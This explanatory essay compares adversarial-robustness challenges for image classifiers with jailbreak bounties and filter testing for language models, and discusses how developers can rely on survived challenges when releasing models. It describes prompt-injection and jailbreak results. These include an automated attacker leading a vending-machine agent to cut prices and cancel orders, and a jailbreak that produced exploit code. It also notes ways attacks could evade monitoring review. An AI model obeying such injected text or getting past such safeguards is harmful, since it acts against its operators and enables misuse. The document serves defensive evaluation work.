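But a persistent person can ask follow-up questions as well as repeat the original, and Sharma and colleagues concede that non-experts could probably recover from some mistakes this way. The model leaves out follow-up questions, along with textbooks, colleagues and other AI systems, any of which might supply a missing step. Each of these makes a partial jailbreak more useful than the multiplication suggests.

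### A partial jailbreak that mattered

The distinction between partial and universal jailbreaks had immediate consequences in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak." It said the demonstration had found a small number of known, minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

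Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, agreed that the model had been doing ordinary defensive work. Anthropic had sent her the report, though she said the company wasn't paying her. The order gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders know the case mainly from Anthropic's account.

Whoever was right about the danger, the company's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak did not settle the matter, because the government was applying a different win condition. The argument that causing harm takes many steps is also weaker in cybersecurity than in chemistry or biology. A single serious flaw in widely used software may be enough to cause harm, so a cybersecurity bounty that counts only universal jailbreaks could end unbroken even if someone had obtained the one answer they needed.

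## Why did the image models last when language-model safeguards fell?

After almost four years of white-box attacks, the MNIST network still read 88 percent of the altered digits correctly, while the filters in Anthropic's public demo were broken within a week. This is the sharpest contrast among these challenges, but it is harder to interpret because the two differed in how they scored success, which attacks they allowed, what tools attackers had, and what attackers stood to gain. The MNIST network may also be a rare exception among many image defenses that failed.

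### Each scoring rule applied to the other case

The MNIST network got about 12 percent of the attacked digits wrong, and people called it robust. In the demo, one universal jailbreak in more than 300,000 chats counted as a break. Perhaps people judged the image model more leniently. The table applies four standards to both cases.

| Standard | MNIST network | Filters in Anthropic's demo |
|---|---|---|
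| Any single success is a break | Broken on the first day | Broken; hundreds of people passed the first question |
| One method must work on nearly every input | Unbroken; the best attack fooled it on about 11% of the digits it would otherwise have read | Broken by the seventh day |
| Share of single automated attempts that fail | 92.5% | 95.6%, in a test of similar filters |
| Share of inputs that withstand every attempt | At most 88% | None of the eight questions |

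The 92.5 percent comes from the white-box leaderboard in *MNIST Challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which started with a single run of their standard search on each digit. The 95.6 percent comes from Sharma and colleagues' automated test, in which 4.4 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded. By this standard, the language-model filters did slightly better than the image network.

The filters did far worse by the last standard, the one robust accuracy uses. Four people got answers to all eight questions in the demo, so the filters score zero. The invited bounty ended unbroken but would also score zero, because even its hardest question had a passing answer in four reports.

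Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for language models in *Position*. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved.

If people had divided their chats evenly, each question in the demo would have faced about 37,500 of them, and the filters are more likely to let something through in 37,500 attempts than in one. One could therefore object that the last standard is unfair to the filters. But the MNIST digits also faced repeated attack, and extra attempts made little difference there. The organizers' strongest opening attack made 50 runs of 100 steps on every digit, and almost four years of further work by outsiders fooled the network on only 162 more digits.

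Scoring therefore explains why one result sounds like a success and the other like a failure, but not why the results differ. The gap between them grows when both are judged by the image standard.

### A box around each image

An attacker on MNIST could change each of 784 pixels by at most 0.3, whereas one in the demo could write anything, in any style, over many turns of conversation.

Rando and colleagues explain that researchers bounded attacks on image classifiers because a classifier's correct answer depends on the input. The researchers needed a rule to ensure that an altered picture of a cat still showed a cat, and a limit on pixel changes was a convenient approximation. A chatbot should withhold dangerous instructions whatever the user has written, so an attack doesn't have to stay close to any original message.

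The best evidence that the limit mattered comes from the MNIST network. Its accuracy on the same digits fell to about zero when only the limit was changed, so that attackers could alter any 12 pixels by any amount.

It would be wrong to conclude that the box is small in the sense of containing few possibilities. Image files usually store brightness in 256 steps, so the rule allows at least 77 values for each pixel, and the number of permitted versions of one digit is at least

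$$77^{784} \approx 10^{1479}$$

A chatbot that recognizes 100,000 different tokens could receive about as many different messages of just under 300 tokens as there are images an attacker could submit to the image model. Nobody could try all the messages or all the images.

The limit gives the defender a precise description of the attacks to prepare for. The Madry group could train its network on the worst alterations it could find inside the box, knowing that every permitted attack would also lie inside it. For some networks, a verifier can prove that no alteration in the box succeeds. Chatbot developers can't write a comparable description of every conversation that might mislead their model.

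Rando and colleagues doubt that jailbreaks are easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because the same information can take many forms and an attacker can divide a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. The opposing argument is that a safeguard only has to stop certain information from getting out, while a classifier has to classify every image correctly.

### Gradient search and human attackers

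The tools for attacking images are also much better than those for attacking text. Nasr and colleagues write that simple algorithms for finding image alterations, which needed little compute, broke defenses far more effectively than any person could. Researchers then tried to repeat this success on text, but Nasr and colleagues describe the methods they used as slow, compute-intensive and routinely worse than human experts.

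Part of the reason is that text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the loss rises, but there is no word slightly different from "bird". GCG, a well-known gradient method for text, tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries in all, to choose 20 tokens. The organizers' strongest opening attack on MNIST took 5,000 steps per digit.

In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people as a group succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the search had one run per scenario, while up to several hundred people worked on each independently. Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs would have raised the search's success rate considerably.

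Gradient methods broke most image defenses, but good attack tools also help defenders in two ways. Developers can use them to find most of a network's weaknesses before publishing, so the robustness they report is close to the true figure and later attacks lower it only slightly. The tools also supply the attacks for adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues say that only adversarial training that searches for new attacks as the model learns has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

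Many language-model defenses were instead trained on a fixed set of known attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, failed on 2 percent of a standard set of prompt injections, but its failure rate rose to 96 percent when Nasr and colleagues used a search that adapted to the defense.

### An automated attacker from 2026

The claim that skilled people beat machines at attacking language models now needs qualifying. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. The model, also called GPT-Red, trained alongside a group of defending models. It was rewarded when an attack succeeded within the rules, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. This resembles the Madry group's training, which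 alternated between attack and defense, but uses a language model instead of gradient search to find attacks.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios it had not trained on, taken from an earlier contest for human attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary of the research, reports success in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for humans. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

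Wallace and colleagues describe the 13 percent human result as an average success rate, not as the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, most individual submissions failed too, but the group succeeded everywhere. Wallace and colleagues also warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

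The comparison also covers only prompt injection. People still seemed better than machines at finding universal jailbreaks in 2026, when AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round despite OpenAI's enormous automated search. Machines can now beat a typical human attempt at prompt injection, but nobody has shown that they beat the best people at every kind of attack.

GPT-Red also tests whether the training method that worked for images can work for text. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack comes from the user's message. That figure alone could be misleading, because the model trained on attacks from the same source. For example, the Madry group's photograph classifier that had trained only on one-step attacks failed completely against a stronger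 search.

Wallace and colleagues therefore held back the strongest half of one set of attacks, along with whole categories of task. In these held-back tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89 percent of the attacks. These results look more like the partial robustness of the image networks than the near-perfect scores claimed for older language-model defenses. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and only outside attackers can show whether the figures hold up as well as the Madry group's did.

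### The image defenses that failed

Most image defenses didn't last either. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defenses accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed without proof to resist white-box attack. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning they made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the network's errors. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the rules set in each defense's own paper.

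The other two used forms of adversarial training. The Madry group's CIFAR-10 network kept 47 percent accuracy under attack, and a related defense kept 15 percent against attacks limited to changes half as large. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had listed several warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, or an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. The Madry group had already checked its network for all of these signs.

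The count leaves out two defenses with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, so it isn't a failure rate for all image defenses that year. But it is close to the record for language models, where Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve defenses. If just one of these 21 defenses was going to hold, for reasons unrelated to images or text, there was a 9 in 21 chance, or 43 percent, that it would be an image defense. Someone who remembers the Madry group's networks and forgets the other image defenses will think the two fields differ much more than the record supports.

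The defense that held also had the most modest claim. RobustML, a public list of image defenses and their claims, includes five for CIFAR-10, and the Madry group's claim of 46 percent accuracy under attack is the lowest. For a defense that fed the classifier randomly altered copies of each image in a set of larger photographs, the claim was 86 percent accuracy under attack on the images the classifier originally got right. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced that defense's accuracy to zero, using a smaller limit on changes to the image than the claim specified. For most of the language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, the claim was that almost no attacks succeeded, so even a modest success rate would have contradicted it.

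People remember adversarial training because it survived, but selection can't be the whole explanation. If the Madry group had merely been lucky, its result should have collapsed as attacks improved, or other teams should have been unable to build on it. Instead, its networks stayed within two points of the group's estimates through repeated tests, and later networks on RobustBench did much better under the same limit.

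Selection also affects the language-model record. The demo that was broken is better known than the later bounties in which nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's two newest filter designs. The comparison should include those designs too.

### Who had a reason to attack

Nobody gains much by making a research network misread a digit. The MNIST challenge offered a place on a leaderboard, and its rules mention no prize. *Ares* (2022), a paper on simulating attackers and defenders, says the usual image threat model failed to motivate people who use machine learning in practice. It cites a survey in which most organizations had heard of adversarial examples but remarked that the subject "looks futuristic."

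The MNIST network may have lasted partly because so few people cared about breaking it. Only nine outsiders appear on its white-box leaderboard, while Anthropic's jailbreak demo had 339 participants. The demo offered up to $20,000 for a universal jailbreak of a well-known company's model, and the contest run by Nasr and colleagues paid $8,000 for first place. Many people also want to jailbreak chatbots for their own purposes.

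Prize money doesn't explain the results very well. The invited bounty offered up to $15,000 and ended with the defense unbroken. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven image defenses without a prize, since a paper that overturns several published claims is valuable to a researcher. A record on the MNIST leaderboard had similar value, and several entries are named after methods from published research. These entrants had the network's weights and years to work, but made only small gains. A large prize might have brought in someone with a new idea, but more people using the same methods would probably have added little.

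Stakes may matter more for what people report. A researcher who fools the MNIST network has good reason to publish, while someone with a working jailbreak may prefer to keep using it. If so, the public record is more complete for image models than for language models, and the real difference in robustness is larger than it looks.

### Images and text under similar rules

Image models have not held up under open rules either, which suggests that images are not inherently easier to defend. The MNIST network failed when attackers could change a few pixels completely, and the open-ended contest that Brown and colleagues proposed had no defenses to test in its main round. Carlini and colleagues point out that even when a model is more accurate than people, small changes to its inputs can often reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing or worse. Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-Red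 to attack agents using only a picture, such as one in a web page advertisement, and report that it had some success in every setting it trained on.

Text defenses can hold when the rules are narrow enough. Nasr and colleagues excluded one group of designs from their tests because attacks on them were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In these designs, an AI agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so nothing in that text can add a new action. This makes the agent noticeably less useful and suits only some tasks. It doesn't work, for example, when the agent has to read an email before deciding what to do.

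Researchers could also set narrower problems for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues suggest limiting attackers to a fixed-length prefix or to small changes within a sentence. They say the field has mostly avoided such limits in order to study realistic attackers, but they recommend well-defined problems to researchers who want scientific understanding. Limiting attacks makes progress easier to measure, but it doesn't make robustness easy to achieve, since Rando and colleagues consider even the narrow image problem largely unsolved after a decade of work.

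The evidence suggests that the image models lasted mainly because the permitted attacks were limited and search tools made it possible to train and test a network within that limit. Selection explains much of the apparent gap between the two fields, and differences in scoring and prizes explain less. The only difference that seems inherent to language is that text changes in whole words, which makes it harder to search than pixels. Trained attackers such as GPT-Red may be starting to reduce this difficulty for both developers and attackers.

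## When can a developer rely on a survived challenge?

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was about a decision that developers of powerful models now face regularly. A model may know enough about biology or hacking to help someone cause serious harm, and the developer has to decide whether its safeguards are strong enough to release it to the public anyway. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to argue that such a release is acceptable. The developer can show that the model isn't capable of helping, in which case the safeguards hardly matter. If the model is capable, the developer has to show that the safeguards are strong enough, and a survived challenge becomes part of the evidence.

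### What Anthropic has claimed

In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a filter system it had not yet released. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the bounty as a test of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, stricter protections that the company expected some future models to need. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also attacked several versions of the filters before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

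The link between testing and release was more explicit for Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model called robustness testing "essential to validating that Fable 5 is safe enough to make generally available." Anthropic expected the cybersecurity filters to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts," but didn't claim they were unbreakable, and promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Three days after the release, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, and that somebody would probably find one eventually.

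Those hours cover several different tests. By June 5, a public competition hosted by Gray Swan had drawn about 100,000 attempts, but those attempts targeted Claude Opus 4.8 protected by similar filters. Only a private competition used Fable 5 itself. AISI was still testing when the model came out. Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer task, though not reliably to the end. AISI warned against using these times to judge how strong the safeguards were, because it had little time and was adapting its methods to a new kind of task. Still, the statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak omits the progress expert attackers were making.

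In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of five levels on the draft scale Anthropic had published by then, so the claim could be true even if someone had found a jailbreak at the second-highest level.

OpenAI's public case for its releases depends less on surviving challenges, since OpenAI appears to have published no bounty results and AISI repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's safeguards. If a safeguard is known to be breakable, the decision to release has to rest on how much work it takes to break and what happens afterward.

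### From hours of attack to expected harm

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could use test results to reach a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In theirs, the claim is that a model with safeguards adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

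The argument starts by measuring the effort needed to get around the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that someone would need answered to cause harm by one particular route. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-teamer showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour of work, with partial successes included. Banning accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer only tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds the time it would take to get another account, as measured by a separate team.

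The next estimate is how many people would make the effort. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and count an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of how long people are willing to work, and *p(t)* the chance of success for someone who works for time *t*. The expected damage per year is

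$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Safeguards lower *R* by making progress slower. Suppose a person needs 40 answers and can use two a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If finding ways around the safeguards adds 25 days, the same progress takes 45. Someone willing to spend 30 days would have finished without the safeguards but gives up with them. In general, if a person uses *Q* answers per day and needs *E(r)* extra days to get *r* answers past the safeguards, then

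$$p_{\text{with}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{without}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The developer also estimates how much damage the same people would do without the model and subtracts it, because only the difference is harm added by the release.

Finally, the developer has to allow for a jailbreak that appears and spreads after release, suddenly reducing the extra time to almost nothing. When Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example numbers, the yearly risk took three months to pass the limit, because most people still had a lot of work left to do. A developer who could repair the safeguards or withdraw the model within a month would therefore act in time. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

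Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Several inputs are expert judgments, including how many people would try and how long they would persist. A survived challenge adds another uncertainty, because if nobody in the test got all the answers, the developer has to extend the curves to more effort than anyone in the test made.

The argument also applies only to some kinds of harm, and it works best when an attacker needs many answers over several weeks. If a few answers are enough, or if the harm can follow within days, the safeguards add little delay and repairs come too late. An argument about novices also doesn't cover more capable attackers. In the system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological threats. A developer worried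 about such attackers needs evidence about what they, rather than novices, could do to the filters on the public version.

### The same bounty for two models

These estimates can reverse the decision. In an invented example, a company protects two models with the same filter. One model could help people forge concert tickets, and the other could help them shut down a hospital's booking system. Participants in a bounty on the filter spend 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and we assume this result applies equally to both models.

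By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one break per 1,000 hours, and the company cautiously assumes this rate. It expects to take ten days to notice and repair each break, and it expects one person a day to use the jailbreak successfully during that time. It will not release a model that adds more than $1 million of expected damage a year.

| | Ticket model | Hospital model |
|---|---|---|
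| People who would attack it each year | 500 | 50 |
| Hours each would spend | 20 | 20 |
| Total hours of attack | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Breaks per year | 10 | 1 |
| Successful uses before each repair | 10 | 10 |
| Damage per use | $500 | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $50,000 | $20 million |

The company can release the ticket model, even though people would break its filter ten times as often as the hospital model's. It could still release the ticket model if it had underestimated the number of attackers by a factor of ten. The hospital model exceeds the limit twentyfold.

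The company would need 60,000 clean hours to bring the hospital model down to the limit through testing alone. Faster repair would help more. If the company could fix each break within a day, expected damage would fall to $2 million, and 6,000 clean hours would be enough. The original 3,000 hours might even be enough if shutting down the booking system took a month of help from the model, since a repair after ten days would interrupt everyone before they finished.

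### Baselines

An attack can fail because the model couldn't have done the task even without safeguards. A developer can check this by giving the same tasks to a model without them. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose hacking tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that if attackers failed, it was probably because of the safeguards and not because the model lacked the ability.

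A baseline also shows whether a jailbreak makes the model worse. Anthropic found that some methods of getting past its filters reduced the model's score on a test of PhD-level science questions from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent. A weakened model may be useless for a difficult task, and a count of successful jailbreaks doesn't measure that protection. But the loss varied between methods, so a developer can't assume that the next jailbreak will weaken the model as much.

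It is also useful to compare what a jailbreak enables with what people can already do using other tools. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing beyond those tools, however many tasks it works on. One of the company's examples is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been dangerous, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because ordinary security scanners detect the flaw.

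A baseline drawn from rivals' models can become too permissive. If every company uses one, each release may seem to add little risk while the total risk from all of them keeps growing. No baseline measures the attackers' skill, either. The unprotected model might complete every task while the people testing the protected one don't know how to get past its filters.

### Planted weaknesses

A developer can test the attackers by hiding known weaknesses in the defense and checking whether anyone finds them. Software engineers call this error seeding. For example, the developer could leave a filter untrained on ten kinds of input, pay a reward for each gap that participants find, and close the gaps before release.

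If participants find none of the ten planted weaknesses, their failure to find anything else is very weak evidence that the filter is secure. If they find eight, the estimated detection probability is 0.8, provided that a real weakness would be about as hard to find as the planted ones. Someone who was 90 percent sure that the filter was breakable should then lower that to 64 percent if no real break turns up. This estimate is rough because it relies on only ten planted weaknesses. The 95 percent interval for the detection probability runs from about 0.44 to 0.97, which puts the chance that the filter is breakable anywhere from 83 percent down to about 18 percent.

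The larger problem is that developers can plant only the kinds of weakness they already know about. Nobody could have planted the flaw that broke SIKE, because nobody had thought of applying that theorem to SIKE. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than real ones, and participants who are busy collecting rewards for them have less time to look for anything else.

Results against an older defense can help show whether a challenge's participants are able to find weaknesses. In Anthropic's later tests, participants found four universal jailbreaks in its older, separate filters, so people recruited this way can find weaknesses of that kind. Their failure against the newer filters is therefore more informative than it would be alone.

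### Attacks by independent experts

AISI's results showed that an attack by proven experts can provide stronger evidence than many more hours of attacks by a crowd, but developers often control the conditions of testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Developers can also decide whether an assessment happens. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested Mythos 5.

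Clymer and colleagues set several conditions for a red team whose failure would count as evidence. Its members should be better at evading safeguards than the people the developer is worried about, and should have at least the same resources. The developer should pay them well for success and make sure they own no shares in the company. It also shouldn't train the safeguards on their attacks, except through the routine repairs it makes for every user. Otherwise the safeguards may become good at stopping the red team while remaining weak against everyone else.

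Even when a simulated attack meets all these conditions, its failure does not show that a real attack would fail. Red-teamers have to obey the law and stop when their contract ends. A criminal could use stolen accounts, buy a jailbreak from someone else, or wait for a better method. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by asking experts to adjust the results for illegal strategies that a red team can't try. This is sensible, but part of the estimate then comes from judgment instead of the test.

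### Monitoring and repair after release

Developers can keep collecting evidence once a model is public. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to continue working after release, with permission to search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. The price of a jailbreak is then evidence too, because if a novice can afford one, the measured effort of finding one no longer protects anybody.

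Anthropic keeps customer data for Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. After a researcher claimed to have broken the model, the company reviewed recent use and, according to SecurityWeek, found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. This is useful evidence, but it depends on the review detecting dangerous content, and a method that disguises content well enough to evade the filters may also evade the review.

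One way to measure this is to check how often monitoring detects people who are known to have succeeded. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists this among the aims of its permanent bounty. If ten participants report working jailbreaks and monitoring had detected only two of them, the company should expect to miss most of the people who don't report. The hospital example's assumption that the company needs ten days to notice and repair a break would then be far too optimistic.

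The suspension of Fable 5 is a rare public example of how long a repair can take. The government lifted its order on June 30, 18 days after imposing it, and access returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after Amazon researchers reported a safeguard failure. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that all eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

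During those 18 days Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. That figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, not similar ones. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extraordinarily strong. The repair took less than the month that Clymer and colleagues allow, but the comparison is generous to Anthropic because the model was offline and nobody could use the jailbreak during the repair. If a developer keeps its model running, each day of repair adds to the expected harm.

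Each repair also creates a defense that the original challenge didn't test. So does a change that makes the defense step in less often. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that reduced the number of biology requests the system handed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. After such an update, the developer has to show that the new version is as hard to get past as the old one.

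Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. This would be stricter than the expiring certificates that Lie and Satyanarayanan suggested, because a finding could lapse within days. For a survived challenge, the conditions would include the version of the filter, the model behind it, and the attack methods known at the time. A developer that changes its filters every few weeks would need to keep retesting them, instead of citing one survived challenge for the life of the product.
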